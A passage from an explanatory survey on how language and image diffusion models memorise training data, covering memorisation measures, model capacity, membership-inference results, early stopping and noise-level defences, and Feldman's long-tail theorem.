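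Regularisation can therefore protect single secrets without making the model worse, if it can separate them from the shared pattern. But the reference penalty is a heuristic defence, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Like privGAN, it may fail to protect a secret that appears in both halves of the data.

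## Memorisation in large language models before overfitting

The language model that memorised a canary before it began to overfit had about 600,000 parameters. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters also memorise before they overfit. They trained the models for many passes over about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and took overfitting to begin at the first pass in which perplexity on held-out text rose. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the two rise and fall together.) Larger models had generally memorised more of their training text by the time overfitting began, and they needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of it.

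### Accuracy counted as memorisation

This result depends on a weak measure of memorisation. Tirumala and colleagues count a position in a text as memorised if the model's most probable next token is the correct one, and they acknowledge that this "can also be seen as accuracy". After "The capital of France is", a good model ranks "Paris" first whether or not it has trained on that sentence. Larger models predict unseen text better, so they would score higher on this measure even if they had memorised nothing.

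Tirumala and colleagues' result on forgetting has the same problem. They trained a model once on a batch of held-out text, returned to the ordinary training data, and tracked the model's accuracy on the batch. Accuracy fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that was higher for larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less, but a larger model that had never seen the batch would also have predicted more of it correctly.

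They also found that models learned nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives. General skill is less likely to explain this, because the surrounding text often gives no clue to a name or a date. Names and numbers are also what privacy attackers usually want.

### Bits saved beyond a reference model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorisation from skill by measuring how well a model compresses a text. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits. A second model, the reference, stands for the general pattern. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference saves:

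memorisation of x = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x))

If the trained model and the reference model both need 12 bits to encode a sentence about Paris, the memorisation score is 0, however accurately they predict it. A reference model that has never seen a particular nine-digit identity number needs about 30 bits to encode it. If the trained model needs only 2 bits, it has memorised 28. The reference penalty, which worked well against hidden numbers in the previous section, penalises a model for this same quantity.

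For independent examples, the sum of the model's memorisation scores cannot exceed the information in its parameters.

However, the score depends on the choice of reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on a larger collection that included the smaller model's training data. If both models have memorised the same identity number, both encode it in 2 bits and the score is 0. A much better reference can also hide small leaks. Suppose the reference encodes a passage in 90 bits, while the smaller model needs 100 bits if it has not trained on the passage and 95 if it has. After training, the smaller model has retained 5 bits about the passage, but its score is 0.

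### How much a model can hold

Random strings avoid these difficulties because their true distribution is known exactly. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. The strings contain no pattern to generalise from, so any information a model stores about them is memorised.

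Researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, and this plateau is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across all the models, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, and the researchers give 3.6 as a round figure.

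Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study of invented facts in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of times a model sees each item probably explains part of the difference. In a million training steps with 2,048 strings each, a model sees every string in a dataset of 36,000 about 57,000 times. In ordinary pretraining, it sees most passages once or a few times, so 3.6 bits per parameter is better understood as a rough ceiling than as an estimate of how much a model memorises during pretraining.

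The ceiling is low compared with modern datasets. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

or about 0.002 bits per token, if it divides its capacity evenly. A page of a thousand tokens would get 2 bits, far too few to reproduce a sentence of it. But nothing in training forces an even division. The same 29 billion bits could also store nine-digit identity numbers for about 960 million people.

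### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated passages of web text. With small datasets, a model memorised more in total as the dataset grew. Once the data contained more information than the model could hold, unintended memorisation fell.

Test loss changed at about the same point, rising as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity and dropping rapidly once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. A possible explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what passages have in common, and those shared patterns also help it predict new text.

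Once the data exceed the model's capacity, adding more text lowers the test loss and also reduces memorisation, which is good evidence for the optimistic view. But some of the measured fall in memorisation may come from the comparison with a large reference model. A small model trained on varied text compresses most passages less well than the reference does, and its memorisation score for those passages is then 0.

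Tests of copying support the result without needing a reference. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to produce the rest. Models trained on very small datasets could do this for every training passage. Models trained on the largest datasets succeeded about as often on unseen passages as on training passages, so their remaining successes were due to generalisation.

### Membership inference on the average passage

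Morris and colleagues also derived a formula for the success of the simple loss attack. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found. In their tests guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. For their 64-token passages, the formula is equivalent to

F1 ≈ 0.5 + 0.67 / (1 + e^(0.52t − 1.12))

where t is the number of training tokens per parameter. (The published formula has the ratio of data to capacity upside down, which would make attacks more successful as data grow. This version reproduces the published predictions.) They tested it on two models much larger than most of those they had used to derive it:

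| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The two middle predictions were 9 and 4 points too high, but the predicted trend was right. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice when computing power is limited, the formula predicts an F1 score of 0.5001. The Llama model above had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

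Morris and colleagues limit this conclusion to the average passage. It also applies only to a simple attack and to text without duplicates.

### Stronger attacks find more

Hayes and colleagues used LiRA to attack models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, yet the attack still reached an AUC of up to 0.70. When they used 128 reference models to attack a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data had been there. LiRA did clearly better than guessing, but 29% of even these most confident predictions were wrong.

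Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared weak and strong attacks on the same documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted documents of their own. They matched these documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The institute's original run provided a nearly identical model trained on neither document in each pair.

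For documents inserted once, the simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.52. Comparing the model with its twin raised this to 0.77, although no real attacker would have such a twin. Even then, the attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training set, more than 99% of those the attack flagged would be false positives.

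The number of bits needed to encode the average inserted document fell by 0.03 per token relative to its partner. That is over thirty times what a model of this size could store per token across its four trillion training tokens, so the model must either lose most of what it gains or never have gained as much from most documents.

The experiment also shows both general learning and memorisation. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers. Papers that the researchers had *not* inserted took 0.06 fewer bits per token to encode after training, because the model had improved at predicting scientific papers in general. Training on a particular paper reduced this by only another 0.03 bits per token. An attacker without comparable papers from outside the training set could easily mistake the general improvement for memorisation.

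Some documents were much easier to identify than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, still at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. Training shifted scores by a similar small amount on average for both, but the posts were short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less, so the shift stood out more. These rates are rough because they rest on few non-members.

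### Repeated text

Repetition raises the risk much more than the average suggests. *Hubble* inserted each text into its models' training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. The next table gives the AUC of a simple loss attack on its largest model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books | Exam questions |
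|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This model had over 60 tokens per parameter, so the formula of Morris and colleagues would predict no leakage. That prediction is nearly right for texts that appear once in the training data, but completely wrong for texts that appear 64 times.

The models also revealed personal details from the texts. When a model of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens, had seen 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already had the rest of the biography could pick the missing detail from a list with almost 100% accuracy. An attacker who had only the person's name did much worse. Models trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed the details.

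Banaei and colleagues found that fewer copies were enough with their stronger attack. The average effect on a scientific paper grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 6% of papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each number of copies above one had only about 100 pairs, so these figures are approximate too.

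### How memories form and fade

Most of what a model retains about a document fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues compared the model with its twin at 24 points during training. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end. Those inserted near the end kept 82%, but their initial effect was smaller because the learning rate was close to zero by then. These differences cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally easy to detect in the finished model.

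That balance depends on how the learning rate changes. In *Hubble*'s models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were not measurably memorised by the end, while texts confined to the last quarter were memorised more than texts spread throughout. *Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive data early. Hayes and colleagues also found that passages seen later were generally easier to identify. Later fine-tuning is not a substitute for early placement, since 89% of the average effect remained after Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into a chat assistant.

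Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why some sequences stay memorised. They used Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and selected sequences that the finished models reproduce word for word. Within the first 1% of training, the loss on these sequences diverged from the loss on comparable text. By step 10,000, when the models' grasp of basic grammar was levelling off, they predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these sequences correctly.

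Memorisation and generalisation therefore developed together, which does not fit the idea that a model starts to generalise only after its memorisation reaches capacity. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, so their result does not necessarily describe the order of events within a single training run. Eichin and colleagues also contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, but agree that larger models forget less.

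To explain forgetting, they compared the direction in which each training update moves the parameters with the direction that would lower the loss on a memorised sequence. For sequences that appeared more than five times in the data, updates from other text and from weight decay tended to point the opposite way. These updates constantly overwrote the sequences, so the model needed repeated copies to restore them. For memorised sequences that appeared five times or fewer, the other updates had almost no effect in either direction.

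This counts against regularisation as a privacy measure, because weight decay gradually erases common memorised text but has little effect on the rare sequences that survive. The evidence is limited, however. Each group had only 32 sequences, and the researchers selected rare sequences that the finished model could still reproduce. This excluded rare sequences that the model had learned and then lost, so some resistance to overwriting was to be expected. The inserted documents in OLMo 2 suggest that most text seen once does fade.

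*Position* (2026), an article on the study of training, argues that memorisation depends on more than repetition and recency. Its list of open problems includes predicting which sequences a large model will memorise. It also leaves open whether developers could safely train a small model on data that a larger one would memorise.

### When more data helps, and whom it leaves exposed

More data serves both goals when it is new text from the same population and the model stays the same size. *Hubble* inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger set memorised them less on nearly every test. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were steadily easier to attack when the training set was fixed at 8.3 million examples. When they increased data and model size together, there was no clear trend.

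This pattern has exceptions among small training sets. For a model of 140 million parameters trained in a single pass, Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC peaked at 0.75 with about a million examples and was lower with fewer or more. The AUC may have been lower at 50,000 examples because a single pass over so few involves very little training.

Reusing old data has a different effect from adding new data. Ten passes over the same examples raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.57 to 0.80. A larger collection also does not protect someone whose details appear on many web pages if collecting more of the web brings in more copies. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but the results with reworded biographies suggest this is not enough when different pages repeat the same facts.

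People who have written a lot face another privacy risk, because the weak evidence from single documents adds up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a set of documents had been in the training data. Their test needs comparable documents from outside the training set and a close reference model. When the only reference was the public checkpoint from before the last stage of training, they needed 87 pairs for the same chance of detection.

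The size of modern datasets gives the least protection to people whose records a company uses for fine-tuning. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise how fine-tuning on a text changes a model's predictions for that text. The classifier had a mean AUC of 0.91 on transformers not used in its training, and identified 17% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did even better on three models with quite different architectures. However, an attacker needs the model's full output probabilities and the version from before fine-tuning.

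Fine-tuned models also copy their training data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for a single pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens. For a model of 1.4 billion parameters, that is less than a tenth of a token per parameter. Given 50 tokens of a training sequence, this model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.015% of sequences from web pages and 4.6% of sequences from the Enron emails. These figures exclude text that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. In a second family of models, the rate grew with model size; a model ten times as large would memorise between about 2.5 and 7 times as many sequences.

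Borkar and colleagues also substantially reduced memorisation, with almost no loss in the model's usefulness, by removing the riskiest sequences from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how unlikely each sequence was under the original model and how much one training step reduced its loss. A classifier used these measurements to predict which sequences the model would memorise. The 1% of sequences it ranked riskiest included over 90% of the memorised sequences in web text, but less than 10% in people's conversations with a chatbot.

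## Diffusion models stopped before they copy

Early stopping gives language models only partial protection, because they memorise rare secrets while they are still improving on other text. It works better for image diffusion models. In experiments on small photographs, these models learn to produce good new images well before they start to copy their training images, and this interval grows with the size of the dataset. A developer who stops training in that interval gets good images and no visible copies. This is some of the best evidence that one remedy can serve both goals, though the model may still have retained much about its training images.

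### Why a perfect fit produces copies

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a training image and have the network estimate the original, at many different noise levels. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and move it towards the network's estimate in small steps, lowering the noise level σ as they go. The direction of each step comes from the score, which points towards images that are more probable at that noise level:

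score(x, σ) = (m(x, σ) − x)/σ²

Here x is the noisy image and m is the estimate of the original.

Training uses only n images. The estimate that minimises the average squared error on them, over all possible noise, is a weighted average of the training images themselves:

m(x, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

Researchers call the resulting score the empirical score. When σ is large, the training images have similar weights, so the estimate is a blurred average of them. As σ falls, almost all the weight shifts to the nearest training image.

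Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the training set consists of −1 and 1. The formula then reduces to m = tanh(x/σ²). If the population follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct estimate is x/(1 + σ²). The table compares the two estimates for a noisy value of 0.3.

| Noise level σ | Perfect fit to the two examples | Correct estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|
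| 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

At high noise, the correct estimate and the perfect fit nearly agree. At low noise, the correct estimate stays close to 0.3, an ordinary value in this population, but the perfect fit jumps to the nearest training example. A generator that follows the perfect fit ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below.

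Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, proved a general version for generators that add no new noise during generation. Every path ends either at a training example or on a boundary where two or more examples are equally near. They conjecture that a path from a random starting point has zero probability of ending on a boundary, and their simulations are consistent with this.

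Some classifiers fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that a diffusion model can't both minimise its training loss and generate anything new.

### A window between learning and copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long this failure lasts. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale celebrity photographs, each 32 pixels square. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second-nearest.

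Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so its starting point moved with the dataset:

| Training images | Good images from | Copying from (300 × images) | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps | none |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps | 207,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps | 9.7 million steps |

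With 1,024 training images, a developer can train a diffusion model for three times as long as it needs to produce good images before it starts copying. With 32,768, the developer can train for almost a hundred times as long as needed. With fewer than about 330, the model starts copying before it produces good images.

The measurements for 1,024 images fit this calculation. The model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. The upper limit for 32,768 images is less certain because that run ended at 11 million steps, when the test loss was still close to the training loss. The true window may be wider.

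Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset is harder to memorise even when the model sees each image the same number of times. They tested this because repetition could have explained why models trained on more images began to copy later. Each step used a batch of 512 images, so at 300 steps per training image, the model had processed each image about 150,000 times before it began to copy, whatever the size of the dataset. For the test, they trained models on 128 to 512 images, using the entire dataset at every step, so that after any given number of steps each model had seen every image equally often. Models with more images still began to copy later, in proportion to the size of the dataset.

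Marion and Wu's result is hard to reconcile with this. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation began, as expected if memorisation depends on how many times the model has seen each image. The two studies used different images and training methods, and neither study explains the disagreement. Both found that, at a fixed batch size, the number of steps before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

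Developers can't apply the figure of 300 steps elsewhere. In the face experiments, doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it began copying. Bonnaire and colleagues also used a plain form of gradient descent, whereas most developers use a faster method called Adam, which produced the same two stages in far fewer steps on synthetic data. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 1,024 of these faces for 100,000 steps, and 75% of its images were copies. By the calculation above, that model should have been safe for another 200,000 steps.

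### Why the detail comes last

In the example with two numbers, the perfect fit at σ = 0.2 jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as the noisy value goes from −0.1 to 0.1. The broad trend, that larger noisy values come from larger originals, is true of the whole population, but the sharp jump depends on which two numbers happened to be in the training set. Neural networks tend to learn gradual trends before sharp changes, so they learn the broad trend before the jump. A larger training set has more jumps, closer together, and fitting them all takes longer.

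Bonnaire and colleagues worked out the timing exactly for a simplified network, in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. The error in each component of the score then shrinks as

e^(−rτ)

where τ is the training time and r is that component's learning rate. The rates fall into two separate groups. For components that the whole population shares, r does not depend on the number of training examples. For components specific to the training set, r is roughly proportional to 1/n when the network is much larger than the dataset. Ten times as much data therefore makes memorisation take ten times as long, but leaves the time needed to learn the general pattern unchanged.

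If the dataset is large enough, the network lacks the capacity to store the detail of individual examples and does not copy them however long it trains. In the simplified network, this happens once there are more examples than units in the hidden layer. Morris and colleagues found that memorisation in language models similarly fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. With a smaller dataset, the network could memorise everything, and only stopping training early prevents it.

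Early stopping is a form of regularisation that both improves learning and prevents copying. Test loss rises if training continues past the point where the model starts to copy, so stopping before then gives a better model that also reveals less about its training data.

### Leakage before the first copy

A model can treat its training images differently from others even when it doesn't copy them. Bonnaire and colleagues also tracked the loss on training images and on 2,048 unseen ones, at a low noise level. The two losses were almost identical at first, but then the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. This consistently happened some time before the first copies appeared. In the later part of the safe window, therefore, the model doesn't produce copies, but anyone who has it can compute its loss on a photograph and get a hint of whether that photograph was in the training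 set.

A search for copies can miss rare ones. If a model copies a training image once in every 100,000 images it generates, a check of 10,000 images will find no copies about 90% of the time.

A developer might respond by stopping as soon as the two losses separate. But attacks on rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion that several recent image generators use, suggest that the loss is too blunt for this. A rectified flow mixes an image with noise in a straight line,

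x_t = t × image + (1 − t) × noise

and trains a network to predict the direction from the noise to the image. For their attack, the researchers in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* mixed a photograph with five different samples of noise, averaged the network's predictions, and measured how far the average was from the photograph. Simple pictures give small errors even if the network has never seen them, so they divided the error by the size of the picture's JPEG file. They trained on half of each dataset and used the other half as non-members.

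| Data | Training images | AUC before correction | AUC after correction | Members found at 1% false positives, before | Members found at 1% false positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 3% | 28% |
| House numbers | 20,000 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2% | 16% |
| TinyImageNet | 50,000 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 5% | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary training loss values for members and non-members overlapped almost completely throughout training. An auditor who looked only at the loss, or used the uncorrected attack, would have missed most of the leak.

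The study gives no copying rates for these models, so it can't show directly that they leaked membership without copying. The CIFAR-10 model had trained for 20 steps per image, far below the 300 at which the face models began to copy, but the networks and training methods were too different for this to show that it had not copied. The timing of the leakage is more informative, because developers often train until the FID stops improving, and the models had already memorised a moderate amount by then. Unlike copying, membership leakage may therefore begin before the images stop improving.

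Van den Burg and Williams found the same weakness in the loss gap in 2021. In variational autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, high memorisation scores appeared before any gap between training and test loss. At a learning rate ten times lower, no gap opened, but the highest score was still about 80. Including that digit in the training data made it about 10³⁵ times as probable under the model, and moved it from an extreme outlier to a typical example of its class.

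The model had learned most digits well and memorised only a few. Removing the images to which a model assigns low probability would not have solved the memorisation problem. In a larger experiment on celebrity faces, more than half of the most heavily memorised images had probabilities in the normal range for the training set. Comparing generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training set didn't help much either, since the results were not strongly related to the memorisation score.

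### Regularising at the right noise level

Early stopping requires a developer to know when to stop, and Baptista and colleagues point out that this can be difficult. They tested a penalty that prevents copying without a stopping rule. The empirical score pulls towards the nearest training example with a strength of 1/σ², which grows without limit as the noise disappears. Their penalty on large scores changes the strength to

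1/(σ² + c)

so that it levels off at 1/c. Once a single training example dominates, the distance between the generated point and that example shrinks in proportion to √(σ² + c). Suppose this happens when σ = 0.3. Without the penalty the distance falls to zero. With c = 0.0001 the point still covers 97% of the distance, while with c = 0.01 it stops about a third of the way short.

Their experiments support this. They drew 20 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and generated 100 new ones. Every generated point collapsed onto a training point with c = 0.0001, but not with c = 0.01 or 0.1. Small neural networks trained with the penalty followed the same pattern, as did networks trained without it that were stopped early or had too few parameters to fit the empirical score.

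It is less clear that the penalty protects anyone's privacy. A sample that stops short of Jane Smith's record is not a copy, but its position still depends on her record and perhaps on no one else's. Baptista and colleagues expect the penalised samples to stay close to the training data. They measured how near the samples were to training points, but did not test how well the samples matched the population or whether an attacker could infer whose records were used in training.

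The penalty may also act at the wrong noise levels. Dodson and colleagues found that real networks do most of their memorising at medium noise, but the penalty mainly shrinks the score at low noise, where the empirical score is most extreme. With c = 0.01, it halves the score at σ = 0.1 but reduces it by only 1% at σ = 1.

One experiment compared two diffusion models of CIFAR-10. The model trained on 1,000 images copied training images in 92% of its outputs, while the one trained on 50,000 copied none. Images were then generated using one model for part of the noise range and the other for the rest.

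| Noise levels swapped | Copying model, with the other model's estimates swapped in | Non-copying model, with the other model's estimates swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% |
| High (σ above 8.4) | 93% | 0% |
| Medium (0.14 to 8.4) | 0% | 92% |
| Low (σ below 0.14) | 91% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 256 images, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Replacing the estimates at medium noise was enough to make a model that copied stop copying, and to make one that didn't copy start.

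Dodson and colleagues explain this by two conditions that must both hold. First, the best fit to the training data must point to one image, which it does at low and medium noise but not at high noise, where many images are plausible. Second, the noisy training images must cover the region that the generator passes through. At low noise they don't, because each one stays in a thin shell around its original, and the network is trained very little outside those shells. Both conditions hold only at medium noise.

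This suggested a simple defence, which is to skip those noise levels during training. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, leaving out σ from 1 to 5 cut copying from 79% to 0.7% and improved the FID from 3.72 to 2.35. The network still had to produce estimates at the missing levels when generating, but it had never fitted individual images there. On the 1,024 faces, skipping a broad middle range cut copying from 75% to 9%. The ranges that reduced copying most did not give the best images here, and a moderate gap offered the best compromise.

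The car result is unusually good evidence for the optimistic view, because a defence against memorisation also improved the images. The dataset was very small, though, and Dodson and colleagues tested for copying but not membership inference.

The rectified-flow attacks also worked best at intermediate noise levels, which suggests a partial explanation. When image and noise are mixed equally, the mixture reveals very little about the direction from noise to image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 in the image and −0.2 in the noise. The average is 0.2 and the direction is +0.8. If the values are swapped, the average is still 0.2 but the direction is −0.8. For data scaled to the same variance as the noise, the covariance between the mixture and the direction is 2t − 1, where t is the image's share of the mixture, so it is zero at t = 0.5. A linear rule is useless there, so the network has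 to rely on more complex structure, some of which is specific to the training images. When some features of the data vary much more than others, the point where the attacks work best moves towards the noisy end.

Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, independently found the same bell-shaped pattern. They found that the data determine where the peak lies, while model choices affect only its height. They also warn that the signal builds up without standard diagnostics detecting it.

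*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* went on to test a defence that is gentler than skipping the middle. Training normally picks t evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers picked it from a U-shaped distribution instead,

p(t) ∝ e^(−αt) + e^(−α(1−t))

With α = 4, the strongest setting tested, training samples t at the midpoint about 55% as often as usual and at the two ends about twice as often. Membership inference took more training to become effective, and the FID stayed the same or improved. The reported AUC is the attack's best over all values of t, so the defence hadn't merely moved the leak from the middle to the ends.

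The change takes no extra effort to implement, whereas diffusion models trained with differential privacy tend to produce worse images. But the change only slows memorisation, so a developer who trains for long enough will lose the benefit. The comparison also uses only the AUC.

### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu argue that "generalisation" in a diffusion model covers both novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that the model's images are not copies of its training data, and fidelity means that they match the population in quality and variety. A model can have one without the other, since pure noise is perfectly novel and a reproduced training set has high fidelity.

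Comparing a diffusion model's FID against training images with its FID against unseen ones does not reveal whether the model is copying. Marion and Wu trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and calculated both values. The two stayed almost equal even as a model went from inventing images to copying them. Training and test images come from the same population, so a collection of copied training images resembles the test set too. The test loss does reveal memorisation, but it is a poor guide to how good the images look.

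The FID also unexpectedly improved, got worse, and then improved again during training, against both sets of images. Marion and Wu see the same pattern in the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, especially with 1,024 images, and cannot explain it, though it did not appear in similar tests on ImageNet. Quality may therefore vary within the safe window, so a developer has to choose the stopping point carefully. Choosing the point with the lowest FID of the whole run would be risky, since a model that copies can also have a low FID.

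Separating novelty from fidelity also shows which changes help both privacy and quality. More data helped both by delaying memorisation and improving fidelity. A larger model improved the best fidelity reached before memorisation but made memorisation start earlier, so the two goals conflicted. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved fidelity. Some researchers have tried to achieve novelty in a different way, by training on images that already contain noise.

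Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" why large diffusion models don't memorise. With millions of images, the time needed to reach the copying stage exceeds any reasonable training budget. This explains the typical image well but is too optimistic about privacy. As Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have found that the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images.

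Duplicates may account for part of this, as they do in language models. An image that appears 100 times in a dataset of a million makes up the same share as a single image in a dataset of 10,000. If how soon the model starts to copy an image depends on that share, it will start to copy the repeated image about a hundred times sooner than the rest.

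## Whether accuracy requires memorising rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that on long-tailed data, any training algorithm that does not memorise rare examples is less accurate than it could be. This is the strongest argument against the view that memorisation is a fault that better training would avoid. Memorisation can look like such a fault because diffusion models, given enough photographs, learn to produce good new images before they start copying.

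### Why examples seen once matter

The theorem concerns classifiers. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species taken from one angle. Every member of a subpopulation has the same label. The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is, and often cannot predict its label without seeing an example from it.

Feldman defines label memorisation for training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

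mem(i) = Pr[model predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, trained on all the data] − Pr[the same, trained on all the data except example i]

where the probabilities cover the randomness in training. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85. The score that van den Burg and Williams used for generative models makes the same comparison.

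Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, and 1,000 of them are the only example of their subpopulation. If each of these subpopulations makes up about 1 in 10,000 of the whole population, together they account for

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10%

of future cases. Suppose also that there are ten possible labels and the other records give no clue to the right one. A learner that memorises the 1,000 labels can get that 10% of cases right. A learner that does not memorise them has to guess, and its overall accuracy is nine points lower.

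The learner could protect some of these people while losing almost no accuracy if it could identify the useless examples. Suppose only 500 of the 1,000 come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other 500 are outliers from subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. Memorising the outliers helps with only 0.0005% of future cases. But the learner has only one example from each subpopulation, so it can't distinguish the outliers from the useful examples. To benefit from the useful 500, it has to memorise all 1,000. The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples, as long as the label given is still the most likely one.

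In general, Feldman proved that

test error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (number of examples seen once that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it has appeared among n records:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In the mixed example above, τ₁ is about 1 in 20,000. Feldman also worked out a standard long-tailed case, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. With ten labels, a learner that guesses on them has an error about 7 points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

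The average memorisation score over a training set is almost exactly the generalisation gap in accuracy. In the first example, memorising 1,000 of 10,000 labels with a score of 0.9 each adds nine percentage points to the gap. A defence that closed the gap would also raise the test error by nine points, so the model in this example cannot have both a small gap and good accuracy.

Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. If the guarantee covers changing one label and all k labels are equally likely, a private learner that has seen an example once predicts its label correctly with probability at most e^ε/k + δ. With ten labels and a negligible δ, this limit is 27% at ε = 1, so the learner in the first example would lose at least seven points of accuracy. Above ε ≈ 2.3, the formula sets no limit. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed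 Data* (2026) analyses the same problem for DP-SGD. Clipping and noise suppress the memorisation of class-specific features, which reduces accuracy most on the long tail. For the same reason, small groups of people may lose more accuracy than large ones.

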